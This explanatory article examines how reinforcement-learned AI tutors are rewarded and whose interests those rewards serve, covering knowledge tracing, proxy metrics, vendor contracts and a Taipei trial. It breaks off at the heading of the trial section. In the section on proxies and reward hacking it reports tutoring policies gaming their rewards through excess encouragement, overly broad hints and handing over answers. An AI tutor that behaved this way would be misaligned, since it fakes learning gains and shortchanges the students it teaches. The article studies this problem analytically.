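# Reinforcement-learned tutoring policies and whose interests their objectives serve

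## Tutoring as a policy trained on a reward

An AI tutor is software that teaches one student at a time and adapts to that student. Some tutors pick the next exercise, while others talk the student through a problem. Developers can write a tutor's rules by hand or train it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. A tutor's actions are teaching moves, such as giving a harder exercise, offering a hint or asking a question. The reward is a number that stands for success, such as the student's gain on a test or the minutes the student spends in the app. Training produces a tutoring policy, the rule that maps the available information about a student to the next teaching action.

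No instrument directly measures how much a student understands, so whoever builds the tutor has to train it on a measurable proxy. Students rarely have a say in choosing that proxy.

The idea goes back to 1960, when Ronald Howard, a founder of the mathematics of sequential decisions, suggested that computers could fit the order of instruction to each student. Two years later his doctoral student Richard Smallwood ran what was apparently the first test of such a policy on real students. Smallwood's own student Edward Sondik built on the teaching problem to develop a general theory of planning with incomplete information, and at Stanford the psychologist Richard Atkinson used models of memory to schedule German vocabulary practice. Work nearly stopped from the mid-1970s until about 2000, when researchers resumed it in intelligent tutoring systems, programs that follow a student's skills step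 by step. Online courses and deep neural networks led to more research in the 2010s. By 2024 researchers were also training language models to tutor, mostly on example dialogues or on preferences between single replies. More recent work bases the reward on how a simulated student performs after the teaching. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor partly for whether a simulated student could solve the problem after the dialogue, and *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor whose reward came from a model trained to imitate students.

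### Sequencing policies, conversational tutors and prompted chatbots

A sequencing policy chooses a student's next exercise or activity from a short list of options. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm that chose among four difficulty levels for each new exercise in a Python course for high-school students in Taipei. A conversational tutor is a language model that teaches through dialogue. Each action is an utterance, so its options are practically endless. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained models of several sizes to tutor on a mathematics problem in a dialogue of at most 22 turns.

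Some systems fall between these. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that has only four actions (instruct, encourage, bring the student's attention back, ask a question), and a separate language model writes the sentence. The policy in *Learning to Prompt*, by Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), is further removed from the wording. It looks up the subject and topic, picks one of 20 ready-made sets of teaching instructions, and hands the whole conversation to an unaltered model.

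A chatbot can also tutor just by following instructions. Study mode in ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2025, runs on custom system instructions that steer the model in every conversation. OpenAI wrote them with teachers and other specialists. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the company started with instructions because it could revise them quickly after feedback from students, though they lead to some inconsistent behaviour. It planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later. The model underlying such a chatbot has usually been trained with RL too, but on human preferences between single replies, not on any measure of teaching.

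Results from prompted chatbots, good or bad, are weak evidence about RL, and studies often combine the two. In the Taipei trial, every student had the same kind of prompted chatbot, and RL chose only the exercises. Training models to tutor is also less common than the volume of research suggests. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded about 88 studies of conversational tutoring with language models and found that 15 had optimised a model for tutoring by any method, including RL.

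### The decision process

Researchers usually describe tutoring as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of making repeated decisions with incomplete information. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the present state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

In Macina and colleagues' version, the state consists of the problem, its reference solution, the dialogue so far, and the student's prior knowledge and misconceptions. The tutor observes only the problem and the dialogue, so it has to solve the problem without the reference solution and infer the student's knowledge from what the student writes.

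The process is only partly observed because no answer shows for certain what a student knows. A correct sum of two fractions may be a guess, and a wrong one may come from a miscopied digit rather than a misconception. The software therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the student might be in, and updates it as answers arrive. Teaching moves also provide evidence for these updates. Asking a student to explain a step, for example, can teach the step and help show whether the student already knew it.

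The transition rule describes how an action changes the state. Nobody knows this rule for a real student, so a developer has to learn from live students, use a simulated student, or write down a model and fit it to data. Macina and colleagues used a language model with fixed weights as the student. Chung and colleagues wrote a formula, calibrated on a pilot course, for the number of serious attempts a student needs per problem. The number falls with each exercise towards a minimum that varies by student, and it falls faster after harder exercises. For a student who starts at 4.5 attempts, with a minimum of 1.5 and a fairly low learning speed (0.2 on a scale from 0.1 to 0.5), the expected number falls to 3.9 after one easy exercise or 2.8 after one very hard exercise.

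Because the model assumes that harder exercises always teach more, a policy rewarded only for modelled mastery would set nothing but the hardest ones. Chung and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for matching difficulty to skill. They set thresholds by hand for which difficulty suits a student at each skill level, gave a reward of 1 when the chosen exercise matched, and subtracted 0.25 for each level of mismatch. The algorithm was thus rewarded for agreeing with its designers' view of good pacing, which they based on teaching expertise and the pilot data.

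A policy earns rewards over many steps, and training or planning aims at their expected sum:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … , up to step H.

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Nam and colleagues give +1 when the student solves the problem and −1 if 20 turns pass without a solution, and they discount each reward by the turn at which it occurs. If γ is 0.9, to take an illustrative value, a solution at turn 5 is worth 0.59, a solution at turn 15 is worth 0.21, and failure is worth −0.12. The difference between quick and slow success is then larger than the difference between slow success and failure. The discount therefore determines how much a student's slowness counts against a way of teaching.

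The horizon matters at least as much, since nothing beyond it can affect training. The policy of Chang and colleagues has a horizon of a single choice. The algorithm of Chung and colleagues looks ten exercises ahead without discounting later rewards. It simulates 50 possible futures for each difficulty level, assigns the exercise with the best average, and recalculates after the student's next attempt. Macina and colleagues use a horizon that ends with the dialogue. Their training made the tutor less likely to gradually withdraw support and assign independent work, which would have brought benefits in later sessions.

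When the reward comes only at the end of a dialogue, the training algorithm also has to determine which earlier moves contributed to it. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) calls this the classical credit-assignment problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues generated eight dialogues on each problem, scored each dialogue as a whole, and raised the probability of the tutor's words in those that scored above the average of the eight. A poor question in a successful dialogue therefore gets the same credit as the hint that made the difference, and such errors average out only over a large number of dialogues.

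### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating from a student's answers how likely it is that the student has mastered a skill. The classical method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from 1994 and is due to Albert Corbett and John Anderson. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, describe it as still among the most widely used models of students. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and needs four numbers for it:

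- the prior, the probability that the student has already mastered the skill;
- the slip probability S, the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery;
- the guess probability G, the chance of a right answer without mastery;
- the learning rate T, the chance that an unlearned skill becomes learned after an attempt.

*Knowledge Tracing* (2022) notes that the probability of forgetting is zero in the standard model, so a learned skill stays learned. Some versions add a nonzero probability of forgetting.

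Suppose the prior is 0.40, S is 0.10, G is 0.20 and T is 0.15, and the student answers correctly. Two kinds of student could have done so. Students with mastery who did not slip make up 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 of all cases, and students without mastery who guessed make up 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The probability of mastery given a right answer is therefore

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.

The learning step then moves 15% of the remaining 0.25 into the learned state, so the estimate becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875, or about 0.79. If the answer had been wrong, the evidence would have cut the estimate to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the learning step would have raised it to about 0.22.

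A second right answer raises the estimate from 0.79 to just over 0.95, a common threshold for declaring a skill mastered and moving on. A designer who adds such a rule turns knowledge tracing into a simple sequencing policy with an implied reward for every skill that crosses the threshold.

The expected rise in the estimate, from 0.40 to 0.49, comes entirely from the learning step, which assumes that an attempt teaches at a rate of 0.15. Before the student answers, the probability of a right answer is 0.48 and of a wrong one 0.52. Weighted by these probabilities, the two revised estimates (0.75 and 0.08) average 0.40, the same as the starting estimate. An answer therefore moves the estimate for an individual student up or down but does not change it on average. When a tutor reports rising mastery, the rise partly reflects the assumption built into it about how well its exercises teach. The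 data may not be enough to determine that rate, since Pradhan and colleagues note that quite different parameter values can fit the same answers equally well.

Whether an answer is right or wrong is sometimes too crude a signal of mastery. In Taipei, almost every student eventually solved each programming exercise, but almost nobody did so on the first try, often because of small errors such as a missing bracket. Chung and colleagues therefore had a language model count the attempts that substantively changed the program, and estimated mastery as a continuous quantity from that count.

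### The usual rewards

Most tutoring policies train on one of six kinds of number, or on a weighted mixture.

| Reward | What it records | Who can observe it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gain | Score after teaching compared with score before | Whoever sets and marks the tests | Minutes for a short quiz, months for a course examination |
| Estimated mastery | Rise in the knowledge-tracing estimate | The operator of the tutor | After every answer |
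| Solved problem | A correct final answer | The student, the operator, an automatic marker | At the end of the exercise |
| Judge's score | A language model's rating of the dialogue | The operator who runs the judge | Seconds after the dialogue |
| Engagement | Time on task, attempts, replies, return visits | The operator of the platform | At once for clicks, days or weeks for return visits |
| Student rating | The student's opinion of the session | The student, who may or may not report it | At the end of the session |

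Test gain is the closest of these to what a school would ask for. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* reports that Bassen and colleagues based the reward for a sequencing policy on the difference between test scores before and after the course. Macina and colleagues divide the student's improvement by the largest improvement possible. A student who goes from 25% to 55% has gained 30 of a possible 75 points, for a score of 0.40. They could compute this after every dialogue because the student was a language model, which could be tested at any time. With human students, the same reward requires a test before and after the teaching, and the policy gets one number for hours of teaching.

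The other rewards appeal to developers largely because they avoid the wait for a test result. Real students often skip the exercises that follow a tutoring conversation, which leaves no test result at all. Chang and colleagues had this problem on a Dutch homework platform, so they used a language model to check each conversation for 14 features, such as scaffolding (support that lets the student do the next step) and signs of understanding. Across 656 conversations with 359 students, the resulting score averaged 0.599 when the student went on to practise and 0.560 when the student did not. The gap is small, and going on to practise is a sign of engagement but doesn't show that the student learned more.

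Student ratings come directly from the person the tutor is meant to help, but students can report more reliably whether a session was pleasant and clear than whether they learned from it. Adak and colleagues similarly argue that learners can judge usability, while measuring learning takes a controlled assessment. They describe the choice among rewards as a trade-off. Frequent signals are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit. Delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely, but they are noisy and in practice often depend on a simulated student.

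### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Each number in the table is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Minutes in the app may well go along with learning among students who use an ordinary tutor, since those who practise more tend to learn more. The proxy becomes less reliable when a training algorithm searches through thousands of teaching moves for whatever adds minutes, because some of those moves add minutes but no learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states more generally that the link between an indicator and what it indicates tends to break down once people or algorithms start optimising for the indicator.

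Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that fails the goal the reward was meant to represent. The term does not imply intention, since the algorithm only reinforces actions that scored well. *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) counts a tutoring policy as reward hacking if it both earns close to the highest attainable reward and breaches set teaching standards, such as a minimum level of progress or mental effort. In the paper's simulated classroom, a policy rewarded for engagement learned to overuse encouragement, which raised engagement more than any other action but did not raise mastery.

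A tutor can raise even a reward that sounds like learning without teaching anything. In the earlier example of a student with a prior of 0.40, if the tutor starts to add broad hints, a student without mastery might answer correctly half the time instead of one time in five. Right answers would then rise from 48% to 66%. If the knowledge-tracing model still assumes a guess probability of 0.20, it counts the extra right answers as evidence of mastery, and the average estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.52 before any learning step, although the student has learned nothing. A policy rewarded for estimated mastery would therefore drift towards broader hints. In conversational tutors, the corresponding shortcut is answer handover, in which the tutor gives the solution or leaves only trivial work to the student. This raises the reward whenever the tutor is rewarded for solved problems and not penalised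 for giving answers away.

Some students click through the hints until the program reveals the answer, which education researchers call gaming the system. This differs from reward hacking because the student does it rather than the policy. But the two can reinforce each other if a policy earns reward for exercises completed this way.

### Performance and learning

Performance is how well a student does during practice, when help is available and the method is fresh in mind. Learning is a lasting change that lets the student solve new problems later without help. The two often rise together, so performance is widely used as a proxy for learning, but they can also move in opposite directions. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions, such as spacing practice out over time, that lead to more errors during practice but better results afterwards. A tutor rewarded for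 right answers during practice can increase its reward by removing these difficulties.

Knowledge tracing is one way to separate a student's performance from learning. It models how slips and guesses affect performance at the student's current level of knowledge, and how quickly that knowledge grows. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study of a reading tutor in which help raised the learning rate and also changed the rate of successful guessing. Counting right answers alone would not have distinguished these effects. They also cite work on arithmetic exercises that varied the colour and spacing of the symbols. Some variants improved immediate performance, while others improved long-term learning.

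The more direct way is to use a better test. A near-transfer test sets a new problem with the same structure as the practised one, so remembering the answer doesn't help. A delayed test comes days or months after the teaching and without the tutor's help, so it doesn't credit a method the student forgot after ten minutes. The delay makes the test informative but hard to use as a reward, since a policy that had to wait three months for each reward would hardly train. Researchers seldom use delayed tests even for evaluation. In the survey by Adak and colleagues, 76 of the 88 studies offered at least some evidence on the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in real people, and one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others set out only to build a component, such as a simulated student or a judge, and made no claim about what students learn.

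## Who chooses the reward and whose interests it stands for

A delayed test comes close to measuring what a student will care about a year from now, but the vendor (the company that builds and sells the tutor) or a research group chooses the reward, not the student. Parents, teachers, schools and governments influence the choice indirectly, mostly through what they pay for.

| Party | Typical interest | Nearest number | Route into the reward |
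|---|---|---|---|
| Student during the session | Finishing the task, understanding it, avoiding boredom | Solved problems, session rating | The tutor's own records |
| The same student later | Still being able to use the skill | Delayed test | Almost none, because the result comes too late |
| Parents | Good marks, time well spent | School grades, renewed subscription | Payment, where parents are the customers |
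| Teachers | A class that can follow the next lesson | The teacher's own marking | Usually none, since marks stay in the school's records |
| Schools and districts | Test results, use of what they bought | State test scores, usage reports | Contract terms |
| Vendor | Sales and renewals | Subscriptions, active users | Direct, since its engineers write the reward |
| Governments | Pass rates, value for public money | Share of students at the required level, minutes per licence | Conditions on funding |

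The first two rows concern the same person at different times. A student who wants the answer at nine in the evening may wish in June that the tutor had withheld it, but only the earlier wish appears in the data.

### From logs to payments to weekly targets

Tutoring software automatically records answers, hints, minutes and return visits. It doesn't record whether a student can later explain fractions to someone else, and it has examination marks only if the school shares them. What the customer pays for determines which of the recorded numbers matter to the company. An engineer comparing this week's version of the tutor with last week's also needs a number that changes within a week.

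Digital Promise's *New Report* notes that school contracts have traditionally based payment on the number of licences, regardless of the effect on learning. The vendor therefore earns the same whether or not its product works, at least until renewal. Some public funders also require a minimum level of use. According to the Utah STEM Action Center's *K-12 Math Personalized Learning Software*, a page from the 2024 funding round, students had to use a state-funded mathematics program for more than 30–50 minutes a week on average, and teachers had to use its data weekly. The state would reassign any licences that a school left unused for the first 60 days of the year.

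In September 2025, a Salt Lake City school district memo to principals, *Assigning STEM AC Math Digital Learning Student Licenses* (McIntosh and Hall, 2025), warned that the state tracked usage and might reassign licences that were not in active use by 30 October. The state had not been able to fund any school's full request, so the memo advised giving licences to the classes or students who would make the best use of them. Minutes of use are easy to enforce this way, but teachers' practices are harder to observe. The Utah Education Policy Center's *STEM Action Center’s K-12 Math Personalized Learning Software Grant Program* found that in 2024–25 fewer than 30% of teachers consistently followed the practices that earlier work had linked to stronger gains. These documents show that a vendor whose policy raised minutes would have a better chance of keeping its licences, but not that any vendor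 trained a policy on minutes.

Where learners or their parents pay, the number that matters to the company is subscriptions. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* reports that subscriptions brought in $996.3 million of the language app's $1,158.4 million in bookings (sales made during the year), or 86%. The company had raised bookings per user mainly by adding what the letter calls "friction", such as more advertisements and more prompts to subscribe. In February 2026 it decided to forgo more than $50 million of such bookings because it believed the friction was slowing user growth. Learners also benefit from that decision, but its target is 100 million daily users in 2028. The letter's key operating metrics cover users, subscribers and bookings, but not how much anyone has learned. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, daily users were up 23% from a year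 earlier and bookings were up 8%.

A newer kind of contract ties part of a vendor's pay to student results. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Standards of Excellence for Outcome Based Contracting*, published by a nonprofit that promotes the approach, calls for at least 40% of a contract's value to depend on student outcomes chosen by the district. FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?* reports that a new Michigan law requires schools to use such contracts if they want a share of a $50 million fund for online tutoring. Duval County, Florida, put about $2 million into such a contract for eighth-graders struggling in mathematics, according to an earlier FutureEd article.

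Even these contracts do not set a weekly target. Under the standards, a year-long program earns its outcome payments in the middle and at the end of the year. The district and the vendor also meet at least every two weeks to review indicators that payments don't depend on, such as attendance and lesson pass rates. An engineer who adjusts a policy between payments has only those indicators and the tutor's own logs to go by.

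In an evaluation for the research organisation WestEd, Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) studied outcome contracts in eight districts. They compared students who scored just below the cutoff for receiving help with similar students just above it. They could make this comparison for four of the ten programs they had hoped to test, and three of the four showed gains. Second-graders with an AI reading tutor became much more likely to reach proficiency, but older children showed no benefit. *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026) reports a gain of 28 percentage points for what appears to be the same product. Each district had also received about $80,000 worth of coaching from the Center, so the evaluation can't separate the effect of the payment terms from that of the coaching. It also didn't test whether vendors changed what their software was trained to do.

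### Strong pay for the measured task

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law, and test scores were one of his examples. Goodhart's law does not cover the damage to the activity itself.

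Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how such damage can come about without any cheating. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test can measure, and work such as encouraging curiosity, which it can't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance, and the teacher chooses the mix of efforts that brings the most pay after subtracting the personal cost of the effort. The best bonus rate for the school is then

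α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one makes the other more tiring. In the denominator, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of chance in the test score.

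The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the teacher drops for each added unit of measured work. Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so σ² is zero and the denominator is 1. Suppose also that an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1 to the school, an extra hour on unmeasured work is worth 2, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. The best bonus is then 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the school should pay nothing for test results, even though it values basic skills and can measure them without error. If each extra hour displaced only 0.2 hours, the best bonus would be 0.6. If work on basic skills made the unmeasured work easier, C₁₂ would be negative and the best bonus would rise above 1.

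The argument for a fixed wage depends on the assumption, which Holmstrom and Milgrom state in a footnote, that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. A bonus for test scores is harmful because it draws them away from that work.

A trained policy has no private interest because it doesn't tire, dislike risk or want money. Rewarding one teaching activity still displaces others, because a session has a limited number of turns and a turn spent on drill can't also be spent asking the student for an explanation. Weakening the reward works less well as a remedy for a policy than for a teacher. A school can reduce a teacher's bonus until habit and conscience outweigh it, but dividing a policy's reward by ten does not change which policy earns the most. A small reward for test scores, if it is the only reward, therefore directs the policy as completely as a large one. A constant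 reward, the counterpart of a fixed wage, gives the training algorithm nothing to learn from, so the policy doesn't change.

A policy's unrewarded behavior depends on where its training starts. A sequencing policy that starts from random choices has no useful behavior to lose. A conversational tutor starts from a model trained on human writing, which includes much patient explanation, and developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the tutor moves far from that model. This penalty is perhaps the closest equivalent of the teacher's unpaid work. The size of the reward then matters again, because a large reward can outweigh the penalty.

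The multitask model applies to the vendor almost unchanged. A company has costs, wants to avoid losses and must divide its engineers' time between work the contract pays for and work it doesn't. Klein quotes a provider who complained of carrying "an outsized share of the risk", because events inside a district could ruin the results its payment depended on. A teacher who objects to the bonus scheme can still spend ten minutes on a student's odd question, but the policy optimizes only the reward that the vendor's engineers gave it.

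Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A school could leave arithmetic practice to the software and keep discussion and writing for the teacher, provided the practice doesn't take time away from discussion.

### Three students and one hour

The choice of reward can also determine which student gets help. Suppose three students score 40, 58 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 60, and one hour of tutoring is available.

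| Score now | Points gained from the hour | Score after the hour | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 46 | 0.10 |
| 58 | 3 | 61 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 1 | 81 | 0.05 |

If the reward is the mean gain, the policy gives the hour to the first student, which raises the class average by 2 points, compared with 1 point for the second and a third of a point for the third. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, as Macina and colleagues do, leads to the same choice. If the reward is the pass rate, the policy gives the hour to the second student, the only one an hour can move from failing to passing, and the rate rises from one in three to two in three. If the reward is minutes in the app, the policy gives the hour to whoever stays longest, which may well be the third student, who enjoys getting things right but will learn least.

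The choice of pass mark matters as much as the decision to count passes. With a mark of 45 instead of 60, a policy rewarded for the pass rate would also give the hour to the first student. The result also depends on how far ahead the policy plans. If every hour kept adding 6 points, the first student would pass the original mark after four hours, but a policy that plans only one hour ahead would predict no reward from the first hour.

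Schools have faced the pass-rate version of this problem. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in the United States in 2002, held schools accountable for the share of students who reached a proficiency standard, and Chicago had introduced a similar scheme in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared achievement before and after each reform and found that reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among students in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. The requirements differed between grades and years, and the pattern of results suggested that teachers shifted their attention towards students near the current standard. Neal and Schanzenbach's slides on the study include a press account from a teacher who was told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", along with those who would pass anyway. A column on VoxEU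 calls it ironic that American states adopted such schemes just as economists were explaining why private firms rarely tie pay to objective measures.

The Chicago evidence concerns people who understood the rule and had limited time. A training algorithm can produce the same neglect for a different reason, even if every student has their own tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method reinforces dialogues that score above the average of their group. Suppose a developer used it with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A student at 40 would fail after all eight dialogues in a group, and a student at 80 would pass after all eight. No dialogue would beat its group's average, so neither student's dialogues would change the policy. The policy would learn only from students close to the pass mark, and would become good at teaching them.

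Outcome contracts can reintroduce the threshold. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting wants vendors to be paid for each student who reaches a set level. If that level is 60, achievement payments alone would give a vendor nothing for raising a student's score from 40 to 59. The Center's standards partly correct for this by also requiring a growth target. With a target of 5 points, for instance, the vendor would be paid for that student.

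Under the Texas Education Agency's *Example Outcomes Based Contract Terms*, a template for districts to adapt, the district adds to or deducts from the vendor's final payment once a year according to each student's result. This applies only to students who met an agreed level of participation and took the test. The vendor therefore loses money when a student participates fully and does badly, but not when a student drops out early. On those terms alone, it is better off if a student who is likely to do badly stops using the product. The Center's standards call for a remedy when a student participates too little or has no test score, but a remedy would remove the incentive only if the vendor bore part of the loss.

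### One tutor trained on three rewards

In a Stanford course project, two students varied only the reward of a personal-finance tutor. All the learners were simulated. Personal finance is a suitable subject for studying the choice of reward because it has no standard exam from which a developer could take the objective.

The tutor chose 50 practice items per session from 16 concepts at three difficulty levels. The students generated 10,002 sessions for each of three simulated learners and labelled the same sessions with three rewards. The first was expected accuracy on a 48-item quiz. The second was success in 40 scenarios that each required combining two or three concepts, such as budgeting and an emergency fund. For the third, a language model compared pairs of sessions against a short description of good teaching, and a smaller model learned to predict its preferences.

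The quiz and scenario rewards produced almost identical teaching. The judge's reward changed the teaching in ways that depended on the simulated learner. With the two learners based on Bayesian knowledge tracing, the judge-trained policy spread practice more widely than the quiz-trained policy, over the equivalent of an even split across four or five concepts compared with two or three. With the third learner, a neural network, the judge-trained policy spread practice more narrowly, over the equivalent of about two concepts compared with three. Averaging over all three learners would have nearly hidden both effects.

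With the two Bayesian learners, the quiz-trained policy also scored lower on its own measure, reaching quiz accuracies of 34% and 43% against the judge-trained policy's 44% and 52%. With the neural network, both reached 41%. This complicates any reading of the project as a contest between interests, because a policy that had truly maximised quiz accuracy could not have scored lower on it. The quiz-trained policy also did no better than one that merely imitated the recorded sessions. Part of the difference therefore comes from how easily the algorithm could learn from each reward, rather than from what each reward stood for. The project does show that swapping the reward can change which concepts a student is taught. However, none of the three rewards depended on what the learner had come for, so they made no distinction between a student worried about a credit-card debt and one planning for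 retirement.

### When the interests coincide

These conflicts are often mild. A student who never opens the program learns nothing from it, so up to a point both the vendor and the student benefit from more use. The Utah STEM Action Center reports a statistically significant relationship between use of its programs and better mathematics results, although keener students and better-organised classes may account for some of it. Outcome contracts also seem to increase use. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Our Impact* claims that 69% of students in its 2025 group of software contracts used the product as much as recommended, against an industry norm of 5%. These figures come from an organisation that promotes such contracts, but it makes sense that a vendor paid for results would first make sure that students log in.

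Software also removes some of the scarcity in the three-student example. A human tutor can spend the hour with only one of the three, but a program can teach all of them at once, so limited tutoring time no longer forces a choice between mean gain and pass rate. The conflict remains where something else is scarce, such as licences in Salt Lake City, a teacher's attention or the student's time in the evening.

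Within a session, a reward for the measured task serves the student when that task supports the student's other needs, which is the case of negative C₁₂ in the multitask model. For example, fluent arithmetic makes algebra easier to follow. The reward also serves the student better if the measured score is hard to raise without teaching, as it is on a near-transfer test.

The provider's interests match the student's more reliably when whoever pays can see what the student learned and can leave. An adult who pays for a language app can cancel it after finding they still can't order dinner in the language. A thirteen-year-old whose district bought the tutor can't cancel it and depends on an adult to pass on complaints. One district leader in the WestEd study, whom Klein quotes, phoned the provider the same day a student reported not being able to understand the tutor.

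## Choosing the next exercise to raise test scores

The Python course in Taipei offers some of the best evidence that a trained sequencing policy can raise students' exam marks. Chung and colleagues ran it with the city government, and students who passed earned a certificate they could use in university applications, so they also stood to gain from better marks. The policy planned using a model of each student's mastery and was rewarded for setting exercises of suitable difficulty. It never used exam marks, so the exam was an independent check on how closely the model and the reward were related to learning.

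### Tracking a student with a particle filter

The policy's model of serious attempts has three numbers for each student in each of the ten course modules: the starting level, the minimum (the student's mastery ceiling) and the learning speed.

The policy can't observe the three numbers, so it estimates them with a procedure called a particle filter. It keeps a list of candidate students, called particles, which the researchers built from the records of earlier students, and it gives each candidate a probability. After every exercise, it compares the number of serious attempts the real student needed with the number each candidate would probably have needed. It then raises the probability of the candidates that fit well and lowers the probability of the rest.

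Suppose the list has only two candidates, who both start at 4.5 attempts and can get down to 1.5. One has a learning speed of 0.2 and the other 0.5. The policy gives them equal probability and sets a medium exercise, for which the model predicts an average of 6.2 attempts from the slow learner and 4.5 from the fast one. The model uses a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, to describe how actual attempts vary around these averages. If the real student needs four attempts, the probability that the student is the fast learner rises from 50% to 60%. If the student needs ten, it falls to 18%.

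By the designers' thresholds, the fast learner would now be ready for a hard exercise, while the slow learner should get an easy one. The exercise with the highest expected reward is a hard one after four attempts (0.80 out of 1) and an easy one after ten (0.91).

This calculation counts only the next reward, but the actual policy plans ten exercises ahead and replans after each one, a method called model predictive control. In Chung and colleagues' simulations, looking further ahead raised the average reward per exercise only slightly, from 0.931 for a policy that looked one exercise ahead to 0.942.

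The starting probabilities matter because homework for a module usually had only 15 exercises, which left little time to correct a bad first guess. A separate statistical model therefore predicted whether a student would be a fast or slow learner, using the student's earlier solution times, code edits and conversations with the chatbot. A language model scored the conversations, giving more credit to a student who asked what a variable represented than to one who asked for the answer. In the pilot data, adding the language model's signals meant that a random fast learner was ranked above a random slow one 72% of the time, up from 64%. The policy benefited less, and its average simulated reward rose only from 0.935 to 0.942. The count of serious attempts seems to have been the more useful signal. It explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for a raw count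 of submissions.

### Rewards for suitable difficulty

Chung and colleagues also tried a standard deep RL algorithm in their simulator. With the same reward, it learned to set the hardest exercise every time, and they had to penalise hard exercises more heavily at the start of a module to stop this.

This follows from the published formulas. For a student with a learning speed of 0.2, the first very hard exercise earns 0.25 because it is three levels too difficult, and the second earns 0.5. Each later one earns the full 1, because the model assumes that very hard exercises teach so much that the student has already caught up. The average over 15 exercises is 0.92 before any penalty, so a policy that ignores the student can earn nearly as much as the carefully planned one. The reward was meant to prevent a rush to the hardest exercises, but under the model's assumption about how much they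 teach, it still rewards one.

Other developers have also rewarded suitable difficulty. In *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), a wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns the difficulty of the exercise, measured from the easiest one available. The expected reward is

(a − a_min) × σ(x − a),

where a is the difficulty of the exercise, a_min is the difficulty of the easiest one, and x is the student's proficiency on the same scale. The term σ(x − a) is the probability of a right answer. It is 50% when proficiency equals difficulty and rises as the exercise gets easier. The intention is to set the hardest exercise that the student can still solve.

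The exercise difficulty with the highest expected reward depends on the student's current level. The table shows it for three students, assuming exercises of every difficulty are available.

| Student's proficiency, measured from the easiest exercise | Best-paying difficulty, measured the same way | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 61% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 75% |

Under this policy, the strongest student would solve three out of four exercises, and the weakest would fail almost two out of three. The easiest exercises earn so little reward that a harder one has a higher expected reward even when the student is likely to fail it. A student who is already struggling might well give up. The paper presents the reward as a way of keeping students at their "challenge frontier", rather than as a direct measure of learning.

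Developers can avoid assumptions about difficulty by rewarding the test gain itself, as Bassen and colleagues did in *Reinforcement learning for the adaptive scheduling of educational activities*. Their policy started with no data from the course and no labels for the skill each activity taught. According to Chung and colleagues, the trial covered linear algebra and involved 1,987 Amazon employees. The policy did better than two other ways of assigning activities when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. That is a weaker result than a clear improvement in learning alone, although a course that teaches as much with fewer assignments also benefits its students. The method needs many learners because each one provides a single reward at the end. In Taipei, the only exam came after the last module, too late to improve the policy for the students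 who took it.

### The trial

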